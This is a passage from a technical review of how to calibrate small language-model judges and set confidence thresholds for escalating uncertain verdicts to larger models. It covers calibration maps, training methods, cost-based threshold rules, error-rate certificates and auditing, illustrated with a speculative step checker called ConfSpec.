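To fit the bias, the engineer runs a logistic regression with z as the input and the reference label (equivalent or not) as the outcome. An easy mistake is to convert z into confidence and then predict whether the verdict was right. This discards the sign of z, so a single bias has to correct both Yes and No verdicts, even though a lean towards one answer makes the model overconfident in that answer and underconfident in the other. The estimate is also less certain with fewer labels. With 200 labelled pairs whose probabilities are mostly around 0.2 or 0.8, the bias is uncertain by about 0.35 either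 way, so a corrected confidence of 0.90 could be anything from 0.86 to 0.93.

ConfSpec would be a good place to try this. If its DeepSeek draft model is so biased towards Yes that a raw confidence of 0.9 means an even chance, the right correction is a bias of about −2.2. A Yes would then need a raw confidence of nearly 0.99 for its corrected confidence to reach 0.9. The labels needed to fit the bias already exist, since Liu and He compared the draft model's verdicts with the target's.

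### Training the small model on its own errors

If the ranking itself is poor, changing the model may help where a map can't. Rabanser and colleagues propose a training method called Gatekeeper, which treats the cases a small model gets right differently from those it gets wrong:

```
loss = α × (cross-entropy, over the right answers)
     + (1 − α) × (divergence from an even split, over the wrong answers)
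```

The cross-entropy term pushes the probability of a right answer towards 1. When the model answers wrongly, the divergence term pushes the probabilities of the possible answers towards equality, which for a yes-or-no verdict means 0.5 each. A wrong verdict given with 0.9 confidence adds 0.37 to this term, one given with 0.6 adds 0.02, and one given with 0.5 adds nothing. The number α, between 0 and 1, balances the two terms.

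Rabanser and colleagues tested Gatekeeper with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model that escalates cases to a 7-billion-parameter one. They scored escalation on a scale where choosing cases at random scores 0 and choosing them perfectly scores 1. Gatekeeper improved this score about sevenfold on the easier set of ARC questions and tenfold on the harder one. Since the score can't exceed 1, the untuned model must have scored at most about 1/7 on the easier set and 1/10 on the harder one, hardly better than random. Prompting the model to "respond with low confidence" when uncertain did not reliably help.

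With a low α, the method mainly makes errors less confident, and this improvement comes with a drop in the small model's overall accuracy. When the model gets a case wrong, the loss only flattens its probabilities and never shows it the correct answer. The method aims at discrimination, although Rabanser and colleagues describe the result as calibration. A model that reached the ideal would give 1.0 to every right verdict and 0.5 to every wrong one, so none of its verdicts at 0.5 would be right. An engineer who wants a confidence of 0.9 to mean a 90% chance of being right would still have to fit a map from confidence to accuracy afterwards.

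*Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann, 2026) applied Gatekeeper to image classifiers and found an extreme form of the same trade-off. On images from ten classes, the α with the best escalation score (0.861) gave a cascade that was right only 58.4% of the time, while the α with the worst score (0.686) gave one that was right 92.2% of the time. Without Gatekeeper, the small model's escalation score was 0.674, barely below that worst score.

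When Mitra and colleagues then added noise to the images, the escalation score fell from 0.686 to about 0.35. At the mildest noise level, the large model was still right 84% of the time and the small one 67%, so escalation could have recovered much of the lost accuracy, but the small model's confidence no longer indicated which cases to escalate. When the images got worse gradually over a sequence of frames, the cascade's escalation rate fell from 50.5% to between 34% and 39%, while accuracy fell by 7 to 12 points. These are image models, and noise in a picture has no exact counterpart in a reasoning step. But the results clearly show trained confidence rising on unfamiliar material, the failure that would do the most damage in a system like ConfSpec.

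### Rewarding an accurate number

A calibration reward trains a model to adjust the confidence it states. *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes COREA, a cascade whose small model is trained by reinforcement learning. The model writes eight solutions to each training problem and states its confidence in each. The reward for a solution adds points for a right answer and for the correct format, then subtracts the difference between the stated confidence and the share of the eight solutions that were right. If six of the eight are right, a stated confidence of 0.95 reduces the reward by 0.20.

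Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters on 16,000 mathematics problems and averaged the results over six sets of questions:

| Small model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, stated number | 52.8% | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Trained for right answers only, stated number | 66.9% | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a probe | 66.9% | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Trained with the calibration reward, stated number | 67.8% | 0.12 | 0.72 |

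Calibration also improved in a smaller model, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, whose ECE fell from 0.60 to 0.07. The probe in the third row is a strong alternative to the calibration reward. It is a small network that uses the model's internal activations to predict whether the answer is right. It ranked answers as well as the reward did, without changing how the model states its confidence. Its scores were less accurate as probabilities, but remapping them could correct that.

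The gain carried over to subjects outside the training data. Compared with using a 32-billion-parameter model for everything, COREA cost 21.5% less on other mathematics tests and 16.8% less on science and common-sense questions, and it lost 1.7 points of accuracy on each. It saved only 6.7% on problems like those in its training data, because they were harder and the small model passed 60% of them to the large one.

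One weakness is that the reward gives every solution to a problem the same target, right or wrong. The model therefore does best by stating how hard the problem is and ignoring the answer. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated this kind of confidence figure and got an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. Such a figure is useful for deciding which problems to escalate, but it would be much less useful in a step checker, which has to tell a draft that ends in 108 from one that ends in 105 on the same problem.

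*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, before training, the three models it examined stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses. This is a further obstacle because reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model writes, and Wang and colleagues proved that the push towards or away from a number is weaker when the model is less likely to write it. When they trained Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters on a calibration reward, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise. The model moved between a few high values until its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on MATH500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

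Zhang and colleagues did see AUROC rise, even with the reward that Wang and colleagues used. The two studies used different models, and Zhang and colleagues also added a term that encourages varied output, which may have produced more low confidence values to learn from. But their model also wrote only a few distinct values after training.

Wang and colleagues propose a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. The model learns from example attempts, each given a confidence halfway between the problem's success rate and that attempt's result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 60% of attempts succeed, a right attempt gets 0.8 and a wrong one 0.3, so the average over all attempts is still 0.6. The examples include low and high confidence values in equal numbers. On 16 tests, this improved both calibration and discrimination for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried,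 with comparable accuracy.

All of this concerns a confidence number written after a worked solution. A judge that answers with a single token writes no such number. Ordinary supervised training on labelled pairs is a more direct way to correct its confidence, because it acts on the Yes and No probabilities. Xie and colleagues and Desai and Durrett both used this method successfully.

### Borrowing the base model's confidence

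Post-training causes much of the overconfidence in token probabilities, so the base model might serve as a reference. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to correct confidence without labels. In the simpler version, the post-trained model writes an answer, the base model reads the question and answer, and the confidence is the average probability the base model gives to the answer's tokens. This requires a second model in memory and a second run.

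The version that needs less compute trains a linear map to predict the base model's last-layer activations from the post-trained model's last-layer activations on the same text. The base model's output layer then converts the prediction into probabilities. For a one-word verdict, the engineer would need only the parts of that layer that score the spellings of Yes and No.

Tan and colleagues report that base-model re-scoring reduced ECE by 42.9% on average compared with the best other methods that need no labels. The benefit varied a lot. On multiple-choice questions, which have fixed answers, as yes-or-no judgements do, re-scoring lowered the ECE of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters from 0.257 to 0.039, while the linear map lowered it to 0.089. On one set of free-text questions, re-scoring lowered the ECE of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters from 0.526 to 0.296, which is still far too high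 for a confidence threshold to be meaningful. Temperature scaling with labels lowered it to 0.091 on the same questions.

The linear map's main advantage is that it transfers. Tan and colleagues trained it on one of four question sets and tested it on another, and its ECE was on average the same as on the set it came from. A temperature fitted on the wrong set had an ECE 0.089 higher than one fitted on the right set. But the transferred temperature still has a lower ECE than the linear map. Over the four sets, Llama's ECE averaged 0.063 with a temperature fitted on the right set, so it would be around 0.15 with one from another set. The linear map averaged 0.20 even on the sets it was trained on.

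*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) took confidence from the base versions of five Qwen3 models and found it worse than agreement between repeated answers on every model and every dataset. These are reasoning models, and a base model given a long argument may assign its conclusion a high probability for the same reason the post-trained model did. If that is the cause, the problem would be smaller for an immediate Yes or No.

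### Using a correction on a different task

Shen's study has the most direct evidence on thresholds. For five models, Shen chose a threshold that kept the error rate on ARC within 20%, then used it on TruthfulQA. The error rate there exceeded 20% for every model, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. The threshold kept 95.9% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers, and about half of those were wrong.

Fitting a separate temperature for each test before moving the threshold cut the excess for Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters from 12.6 points to 0.9, although the model then kept only 34.8% of its answers. Llama's excess stayed at about 30 points. The results differed because Gemma had better discrimination on TruthfulQA, with an AUROC of 0.640 compared with Llama's 0.519. Recalibration can correct a shifted confidence scale, but Llama's confidence hardly separated its right answers from its wrong ones on that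 test.

Shen found that using one temperature per task for all models, which would save a lot of labelling, gave much worse calibration than fitting one for each model and task. Across the 14 combinations where temperature scaling works, the average ECE was 0.157 with a single temperature for everything, 0.155 with one per task, and 0.072 with one per model and task. Shen did not report results for one temperature per model, but the individual values suggest that it would do badly. The best temperature for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters was 0.97 on ARC and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. A stated confidence of 0.95 would stay at 0.95 with the ARC temperature but drop to 0.58 with the TruthfulQA temperature.

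For a step checker, part of the shift between tasks is predictable. If only the share of equivalent pairs changes, the correct bias changes by the difference in the log-odds of the two shares. For the drop from 63% to 35% between the mathematics and science problems of Fu and colleagues, that is:

```
ln(0.35 / 0.65) − ln(0.63 / 0.37) = −0.62 − 0.53 = −1.15
```

An engineer could make this adjustment with only an estimate of the new pass rate. But it won't account for a change in the errors themselves, and wrong science steps may well be harder to recognise than wrong arithmetic.

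### Rewording and compression

Xia and colleagues studied how much a model's confidence changes when only the wording changes. They tested ten ways of obtaining a confidence score on eleven models, most of them with 7 billion parameters or more. In one test, they kept the question, reworded the instruction in ten ways, and compared confidence across the wordings that led to equivalent answers. In another, they sampled ten answers to the same prompt and checked whether confidence stayed the same for answers with the same meaning and changed for answers with different meanings.

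The method closest to a verification judgement asks the model whether an answer is true and uses the probability of "True" as its confidence. Across the rewordings, this confidence had an average standard deviation of 5 to 7 points on two of the question sets. Xia and colleagues consider this robust, but it is less reassuring when a threshold is applied, since a verdict at 0.92 could easily fall below 0.9 with another wording. The rewordings were also mild, such as "provide an answer to the question" for "answer the question". Karmakar and Chatterjee saw far larger effects when they moved the instruction elsewhere in the prompt.

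Most methods did badly at telling different answers apart. The True-or-False method was among the best, but its gap in confidence between answers with different meanings was only 18 to 25 points larger than its gap between answers with the same meaning. Xia and colleagues applied Platt scaling, fitted on training questions, to the probability of the whole answer. On science questions, this reduced the difference between these gaps from 0.17 to 0.04, mostly because it squeezed the confidence figures into a narrower range. The narrower range also made the figures look steadier under rewording. AUROC stayed at 0.68, as Shen's proof requires. ECE rose slightly on the science questions, from 0.08 to 0.10, and fell from 0.39 to 0.28 on a harder set.

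The same test would suit a step checker, and it needs hardly any labelling. An engineer can reword the draft step about the coat and check whether the judge's confidence stays the same, then change 108 to 105 and check whether the verdict changes. If changing the figure barely changes z, no map applied to z will help.

Shen reworded the prompt for three models, and maps brought the ECE on TruthfulQA down to 0.09 or less with the new wording as well. Shen does not report how a map fitted with one wording performs with the other, so the safe course is to refit the map whenever the prompt changes.

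The same caution applies to quantisation, which engineers often use to save memory by storing a small model's parameters with fewer bits, and which slightly changes the scores behind every verdict. Shen ran all eleven models with one quantisation scheme and lists this as a limitation, so the results can't show whether a map still works when the format changes. A shift of 0.5 in z towards Yes is enough to move a confidence from 0.86 to 0.91, so the labelled verdicts should come from the same quantised version that will run in the finished system.

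## Setting the threshold and sending uncertain cases to a larger model

An engineer can use labelled verdicts to measure how often a particular model, with a given prompt and task, is right when its confidence is 0.9. Whether 0.9 is high enough to keep a verdict also depends on how much harm an error would do, how much it costs to send the case to the larger model, and how often the larger model is wrong.

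### The rule from costs

Suppose a wrong verdict costs C, running the larger model costs k, and the larger model errs at rate e. If the small model's verdict has a true chance p of being right, the two options compare like this:

```
Keep the verdict:  expected cost = (1 − p) × C
Escalate:          expected cost = k + e × C

Keep it if (1 − p) × C ≤ k + e × C, which means p ≥ 1 − e − k/C
```

The formula leaves out the small model's own run because that run has already happened when the system decides whether to escalate. If the larger model errs 5% of the time and an error is as bad as twenty escalations, then e and k/C are both 0.05 and the threshold is 0.90. If an error is only as bad as two escalations, the threshold falls to 0.45 and a yes-or-no verdict never needs escalating. The threshold can't exceed 0.95 however bad an error is, because above that point the larger model is more likely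 to be wrong than the small one.

The rule uses the true chance of being right, and an overconfident model misstates it. Take 10,000 verdicts with a stated confidence of 0.95, and count each escalation as a twentieth of an error:

| | Errors | Cost of escalation | Total cost, in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all, if 0.95 means 0.95 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Keep all, if 0.95 means 0.85 | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 |
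| Escalate all | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

If the small model's confidence is accurate, keeping these verdicts costs half as much as escalating them. If the verdicts are right only 85% of the time, keeping them costs 50% more than escalating them, and the system would do better to escalate every case in this range.

Miscalibration causes this damage only when the stated and true values fall on opposite sides of the threshold. A stated confidence of 0.99 leads to the same decision as a true value of 0.93. Confidence therefore needs to be accurate mainly near the threshold. *Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration* (2026) derives the same threshold rule and proves that the average loss from following it is no greater than the small model's calibration error. In the example, the loss is 0.05 errors per verdict and the calibration error is 0.10. The threshold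 doesn't depend on the small model, so it can stay the same when another well-calibrated model replaces it.

The rule goes back to C. K. Chow's 1970 study of pattern recognition systems that can reject a pattern instead of classifying it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states Chow's rule for two classes. If a rejection counts as 0.2 of an error, the system should answer when one class has a probability above 0.8 and reject the case otherwise. This is the rule above with e set to zero, which means that whoever receives the rejected cases is assumed to be always right. Gupta and colleagues call Chow's rule "remarkably hard to surpass" for ordinary classification. But Chow assumed that the true probabilities were known, and *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that in real problems they usually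 are not.

### Separate thresholds for Yes and No

False acceptances do more damage than false rejections, so C differs between the two verdicts. For simplicity, this example assumes that the larger model is always right. If a false acceptance is as bad as twenty escalations and a false rejection is as bad as four, a Yes needs at least a 95% chance of being right to avoid escalation, while a No needs only 75%. ConfSpec uses a threshold of 0.9 for both. Under these assumptions, it would accept steps too readily and escalate too many rejections to the target model.

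Errors in the probabilities, such as a lean towards Yes, are another reason to set a separate threshold for each answer. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a threshold for each class. However, each threshold needs its own labelled verdicts, which may be scarce if one of the two answers is rare.

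### When the larger model fails on the same cases

So far e has been one number for all cases, but in practice a larger model is nearly always right on some cases and hardly better than the small model on others. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) derives the best possible rule, which is to escalate a case if the larger model's chance of being right on it exceeds the small model's by more than the relative cost of escalation.

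Suppose the small model has a 70% chance of being right on each of two pairs of steps. One pair involves a hard calculation that the larger model gets right 95% of the time. The other is ambiguous, and the larger model gets it right 72% of the time. With k/C at 0.05, escalation is worthwhile for the calculation, where it adds 25 percentage points, but not for the ambiguous pair, where it adds two. A confidence threshold can't separate the two pairs, so it will escalate both or neither.

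Jitkrittum and colleagues proved that confidence alone is enough to decide which cases to send to the larger model if it ranks cases in the same order as the larger model's advantage does. This holds, for example, when the larger model's error rate is the same on every case. A system that only has to reproduce the target model's verdicts meets this condition, because the target is then right by definition. A threshold on accurate confidence is therefore sufficient for ConfSpec's purpose, but it may not be when the verdicts have to be correct by some outside standard.

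Jitkrittum and colleagues showed how confidence can fail by pairing a small image classifier with a larger one that had been trained on every dog picture in the data but only 2% or 4% of the rest. The confidence rule sent the larger model non-dog pictures, which it classified badly. In another test, they gave some classes random labels, and the rule sent the larger model images that neither model could classify. When the larger model had been trained on all the pictures, the confidence rule did about as well as a rule that could also use the larger model's confidence.

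*Signed Rescue Routing* (2026) counts an escalation as a rescue if it replaces a wrong answer with a right one and as harm if it does the reverse. If both models are right or both are wrong, the escalation only costs money. Low confidence can be a poor predictor of rescues. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) reports that larger models corrected 15% to 18% of all small-model answers on a multilingual reasoning test, but the corrections were not concentrated among low-confidence answers. Even in the most confident fifth of answers, the small models were wrong 63% to 86% of the time, and the larger models corrected only 16% to 22% of those errors. Confidence was more useful when the task was to sort texts by topic, where it identified correctable errors with an AUROC of 0.705.

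Judges also share errors. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that a cascade can beat its larger judge only by keeping verdicts that the smaller judge gets right and the larger one gets wrong. On texts that people had rated on a scale, they found at most 14 of these per data set, even with the best cascade for each. Where Jev was most confident, the other judge repeated between 80.5% and 92.8% of its errors, against a baseline of 34% to 64%, so escalating those verdicts would have corrected few errors. Keeping them therefore adds few errors compared with using the larger judge throughout, though the shared errors are still wrong by people's standards.

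### Estimating the larger model's advantage

The best rule for sending a case to the larger model depends on how well that model would do on it, but a cascade is meant to avoid running the larger model on every case. Several recent systems instead predict how much better the larger model would do than the small one.

*Arbitrage* (Maheswaran, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to writing steps. It sets out to improve a method in which a reward model scores each draft step and the target model rewrites any step that scores too low. When the target rewrote 70% of the steps, about 40% of all steps were rewritten without scoring any better, so more than half of the rewriting was wasted. Often the draft step had been fine, or the target made the same mistake.

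Arbitrage adds a router, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reads the draft step and predicts whether the target's version would score higher. Maheswaran and colleagues trained it on problems for which both models had written steps. At the same accuracy, the system was up to 1.62 times as fast as the older method on MATH500 and up to 1.97 times as fast on olympiad problems. It achieved these speedups even though the router's predictions had a rank correlation of only about 0.15 with the target's actual advantage in score, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. The correlation may be low partly because the advantage is the difference between two scores from an imperfect reward model and is close to zero for most steps.

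Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, choose between a small and a larger model without a router. They calibrate both models on labelled cases, group the cases by the small model's confidence and compute how much more confident the larger model is in each group. The system keeps the small model's answer in the groups where that advantage is smallest. With Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, this method scored 0.70 on general knowledge questions, 0.69 on programming and 0.75 on grade-school mathematics, on a scale where random routing scores 0.5. Calibration reduced the small model's ECE on the knowledge questions from 0.183 to 0.090.

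This method groups cases only by the small model's confidence, so it can't separate the hard calculation from the ambiguous pair if both have the same confidence. But it can detect a range of low confidence in which escalation is pointless, whereas a plain threshold would escalate every case in that range. Hao and colleagues compared it with random routing, a trained router and an uncalibrated version of itself, but not with a plain threshold, so we don't know how much it improves on ordinary practice.

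Warren and Dras (2025) ran the most relevant test for a yes-or-no judge in *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence*. They trained an 86-million-parameter model to predict, from the question alone, how likely a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was to answer correctly. A simple classifier combined this prediction with signals from several internal layers of the 13-billion-parameter model that answered first, to estimate the chance that sending the question to the larger model would turn a wrong answer into a right one.

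On five sets of questions, this cascade escalated 9% to 18% of cases and matched the accuracy of an ordinary confidence cascade that escalated 20%. The largest saving was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage. There, this cascade escalated 15.1% of the questions to match a confidence cascade that escalated 40%, which cut the total cost by 42.5%.

However, the prediction about the larger model did not contribute to that result. On BoolQ, the cascade did slightly better with only the small model's internal signals, and even the larger model's real confidence did not help. Warren and Dras suggest that confidence is less informative when a guess is right half the time. So for yes-or-no judgements, improving the small model's signal may help more than predicting what the larger model will do.

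### Certifying an error rate

Costs are often hard to state, and an engineer may prefer a limit, such as at most 1% errors among the accepted verdicts. A raw confidence threshold can't provide this, because, as *Conformal Cascade* (2026) notes, no formula converts a target error rate into a threshold. Finding a threshold whose error rate in a labelled sample is below 1% isn't enough either, since the sample may have been lucky. The standard remedy is to calculate how bad the true rate could plausibly be:

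1. Draw a random sample from the cases the system will handle, and run the small model on it.
2. For each candidate threshold, count the accepted verdicts and the errors among them. Only accepted verdicts need labels.
3. Compute the Clopper-Pearson upper bound. This is the highest true error rate at which so few errors would still have a 5% chance of occurring.
4. If there are several candidate thresholds, divide the 5% by their number, because each extra attempt is another chance to be lucky.
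5. Use the lowest threshold whose bound is within the limit. If none qualifies, escalate everything.

The calculation is simplest when the sample contains no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of n accepted verdicts without an error would be 0.99 to the power n, and this has to be at most 5%:

```
One threshold:   0.99^n ≤ 0.05     n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99  = 298.1, so 299
Ten thresholds:  0.99^n ≤ 0.005    n ≥ ln 0.005 / ln 0.99 = 527.2, so 528
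```

If one verdict is wrong, the number of labelled verdicts required rises from 299 to 473. An engineer should plan for more labels than the minimum, because a judge with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of making no errors in 299 verdicts.

The 299 verdicts must also be independent. Steps from the same solution share a problem and a line of reasoning, so thirty steps from each of ten solutions provide much less evidence than one step from each of 299 solutions. Taking one random step from each solution avoids this dependence.

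This kind of certificate limits the average error rate across accepted verdicts, whereas the cost rule applies to each verdict. Suppose a system accepts 900 verdicts that are right 99.5% of the time and 100 verdicts, just above the acceptance threshold, that are right 80% of the time. The overall error rate is 2.45%, which is within a 5% limit. But with a cost threshold of 0.90, the system should have sent those 100 verdicts to the larger model.

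Shen applied the procedure to the stated confidence of eleven small models on two tests, with 200 labelled questions per test. With a limit of 20% errors, only three of the 22 combinations of model and test received a threshold:

| Model and test | Share of answers kept | Errors among kept answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion, science questions | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, science questions | 93.3% | 10.8% |
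| Qwen2.5, 14 billion, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

With a limit of 10%, none did. This is partly because the samples were small, since the 14-billion-parameter model's actual error rate on the science questions was below 10%. A threshold that keeps all 200 questions can pass a 10% limit with at most 12 errors, or at most 8 if there are twenty candidate thresholds. A model with an 8% error rate would make about 16 errors, and certifying it would probably take more than a thousand labelled questions.

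Shen also shows that the same labelled set can be used both to fit a Platt map and to choose the threshold, because the map doesn't change which answers each cutoff keeps. This doesn't hold for isotonic regression, which uses the labels to decide which confidence values to merge.

### A guarantee for a cascade of judges

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) extended the procedure to a cascade of models that judge which of two texts people would prefer. Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, judges first. If its confidence is too low, the pair goes to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and then to GPT-4 if GPT-3.5's confidence is too low. If GPT-4's confidence is also too low, the cascade leaves the pair undecided.

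Jung and colleagues avoid the correction for trying several thresholds by testing them in a fixed order, from the highest down, and stopping at the first failure. If the error rate rises as the threshold falls, the procedure can go wrong only by accepting the first threshold that is too low, and a single test keeps the chance of that small. With this method, 299 verdicts would be enough for a 1% limit however many thresholds were on the list, but the first threshold has to keep at least that many or its test will fail for lack of data. For a cascade, they divide the permitted chance of failure among the judges and set each judge's threshold using only the cases that earlier judges passed on to it.

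They tested this on summaries, aiming for 90% agreement with people and accepting a 10% chance of missing that target. They repeated the experiment with 1,000 random splits of the data, using 500 labelled pairs each time to set the thresholds:

| How the threshold was set | Runs that reached 90% agreement | Pairs decided |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone, confidence of at least 0.9 | 42.0% | 89.6% |
| Cascade, confidence of at least 0.9 for each judge | 0% | 64.6% |
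| GPT-4 alone, sample error below 10% | 47.5% | 57.7% |
| Cascade, upper bound below 10% | 90.8% | 55.7% |

Treating a confidence of 0.9 as a 90% chance of being correct failed in every run of the cascade. Choosing the threshold by the sample error alone worked about half the time, as expected, since the sample error is about as likely to underestimate the true error as to overestimate it. Only the threshold chosen by the upper bound on the error was as reliable as intended, and the two smaller models still made more than half of the cascade's decisions.

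The guarantee doesn't require calibrated confidence, but the number of cases a judge can decide depends on how well its confidence separates correct judgements from incorrect ones. When Mistral-7B chose between two chatbot replies, its token probability had an ECE of 0.374 and an AUROC of 0.457, which is worse than chance. This is further evidence that limiting a small model to two answers isn't enough to make it well calibrated. Jung and colleagues improved the signal by showing the model examples of several people's preferences and averaging its probabilities across sets of these examples, which lowered the ECE to 0.075 and raised the AUROC to 0.632.

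With five such sets, though, the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as running GPT-4 once on every pair of chatbot replies. With one set, it cost 0.66 times as much and decided nearly as many pairs (60.9%, compared with 63.2% for five sets).

A step checker has to decide every pair, so it uses the target model's verdict when the small model is uncertain. The certificate then covers the small model's accepted verdicts but not the target model's errors on the remaining pairs.

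Conformal Cascade computes a set of answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one in, say, 95% of all cases, and accepts the small model's answer if the set has only one member. The 5% of cases where the set misses the right answer may all be among those accepted. If the system accepts half of all cases, up to 10% of its accepted answers could therefore be wrong. The binomial bound is a better choice for an engineer who needs to limit the error rate among accepted answers.

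### Auditing accepted verdicts

Once the system is running, only escalated cases receive a second verdict, so the cascade won't reveal whether the small model has started making confident errors more often. The engineer therefore has to have someone check a random sample of accepted verdicts. The sample must cover the whole accepted range, because checking only verdicts near the threshold would miss the most confident mistakes.

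The number of audits depends on how small a rise has to be noticed. The figures below assume a normal error rate of 1%. The alarm has at most a 5% chance of going off when nothing has changed, and a 90% chance of going off when the error rate has risen to the level shown:

| Error rate rises from 1% to | Audits needed | Errors that trigger the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 132 | 4 |
| 3% | 390 | 8 |
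| 2% | about 1,235 | 19 |

A system that accepts 10,000 verdicts a day and audits 1% of them would need a day and a half to collect enough audited verdicts to detect a rise in the error rate to 5%. Detecting a rise to 2% would take more than twelve days, during which about 2,470 errors would get through instead of 1,235. Checking the error count after every batch makes false alarms more likely, for the same reason that trying several thresholds does, so frequent checks need a stricter criterion for raising an alarm.

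If the system only has to match the target model, the target can do the auditing, and each audit requires one escalation. If the verdicts have to be correct, people should check at least some of them. In Rao and Callison-Burch's data, a larger judge repeated more than 80% of the small model's most confident errors, so an audit by such a judge would miss most of the errors it is meant to find.

Audits also matter because a certificate is valid only while new cases resemble the labelled sample. Suppose the accepted verdicts have an error rate of 0.5% on easy problems and 5% on hard ones. If nine in ten accepted verdicts are on easy problems, the overall rate is 0.95%, which is within a 1% limit. If users start to send more hard problems and half the accepted verdicts come from them, the rate rises to 2.75%, even though the model, prompt and threshold haven't changed.

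Some shifts matter much more than others. Jung and colleagues set their thresholds on replies from one group of chatbots and tested them on replies from another, and the cascade still reached its target in more than 90% of runs. That shift was mild because the kind of conversation stayed the same. When Shen's thresholds were moved from science questions to TruthfulQA, every model exceeded the limit. In Hao and colleagues' study, heavily corrupting the images reduced the routing score from 0.80 to between 0.54 and 0.64, close to the 0.5 expected from random routing.

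The escalation rate is easy to monitor, but it does not reliably show when the inputs have changed, because a model that stays confident on unfamiliar cases will not escalate more of them.

In a system like ConfSpec, lowering the threshold can change the pairs that the draft model judges, because later steps build on any step that was wrongly accepted. Labelled pairs should therefore come from runs that use the intended threshold. After the system changes, it is safest to send every verdict to the larger model until the engineer has a fresh sample.
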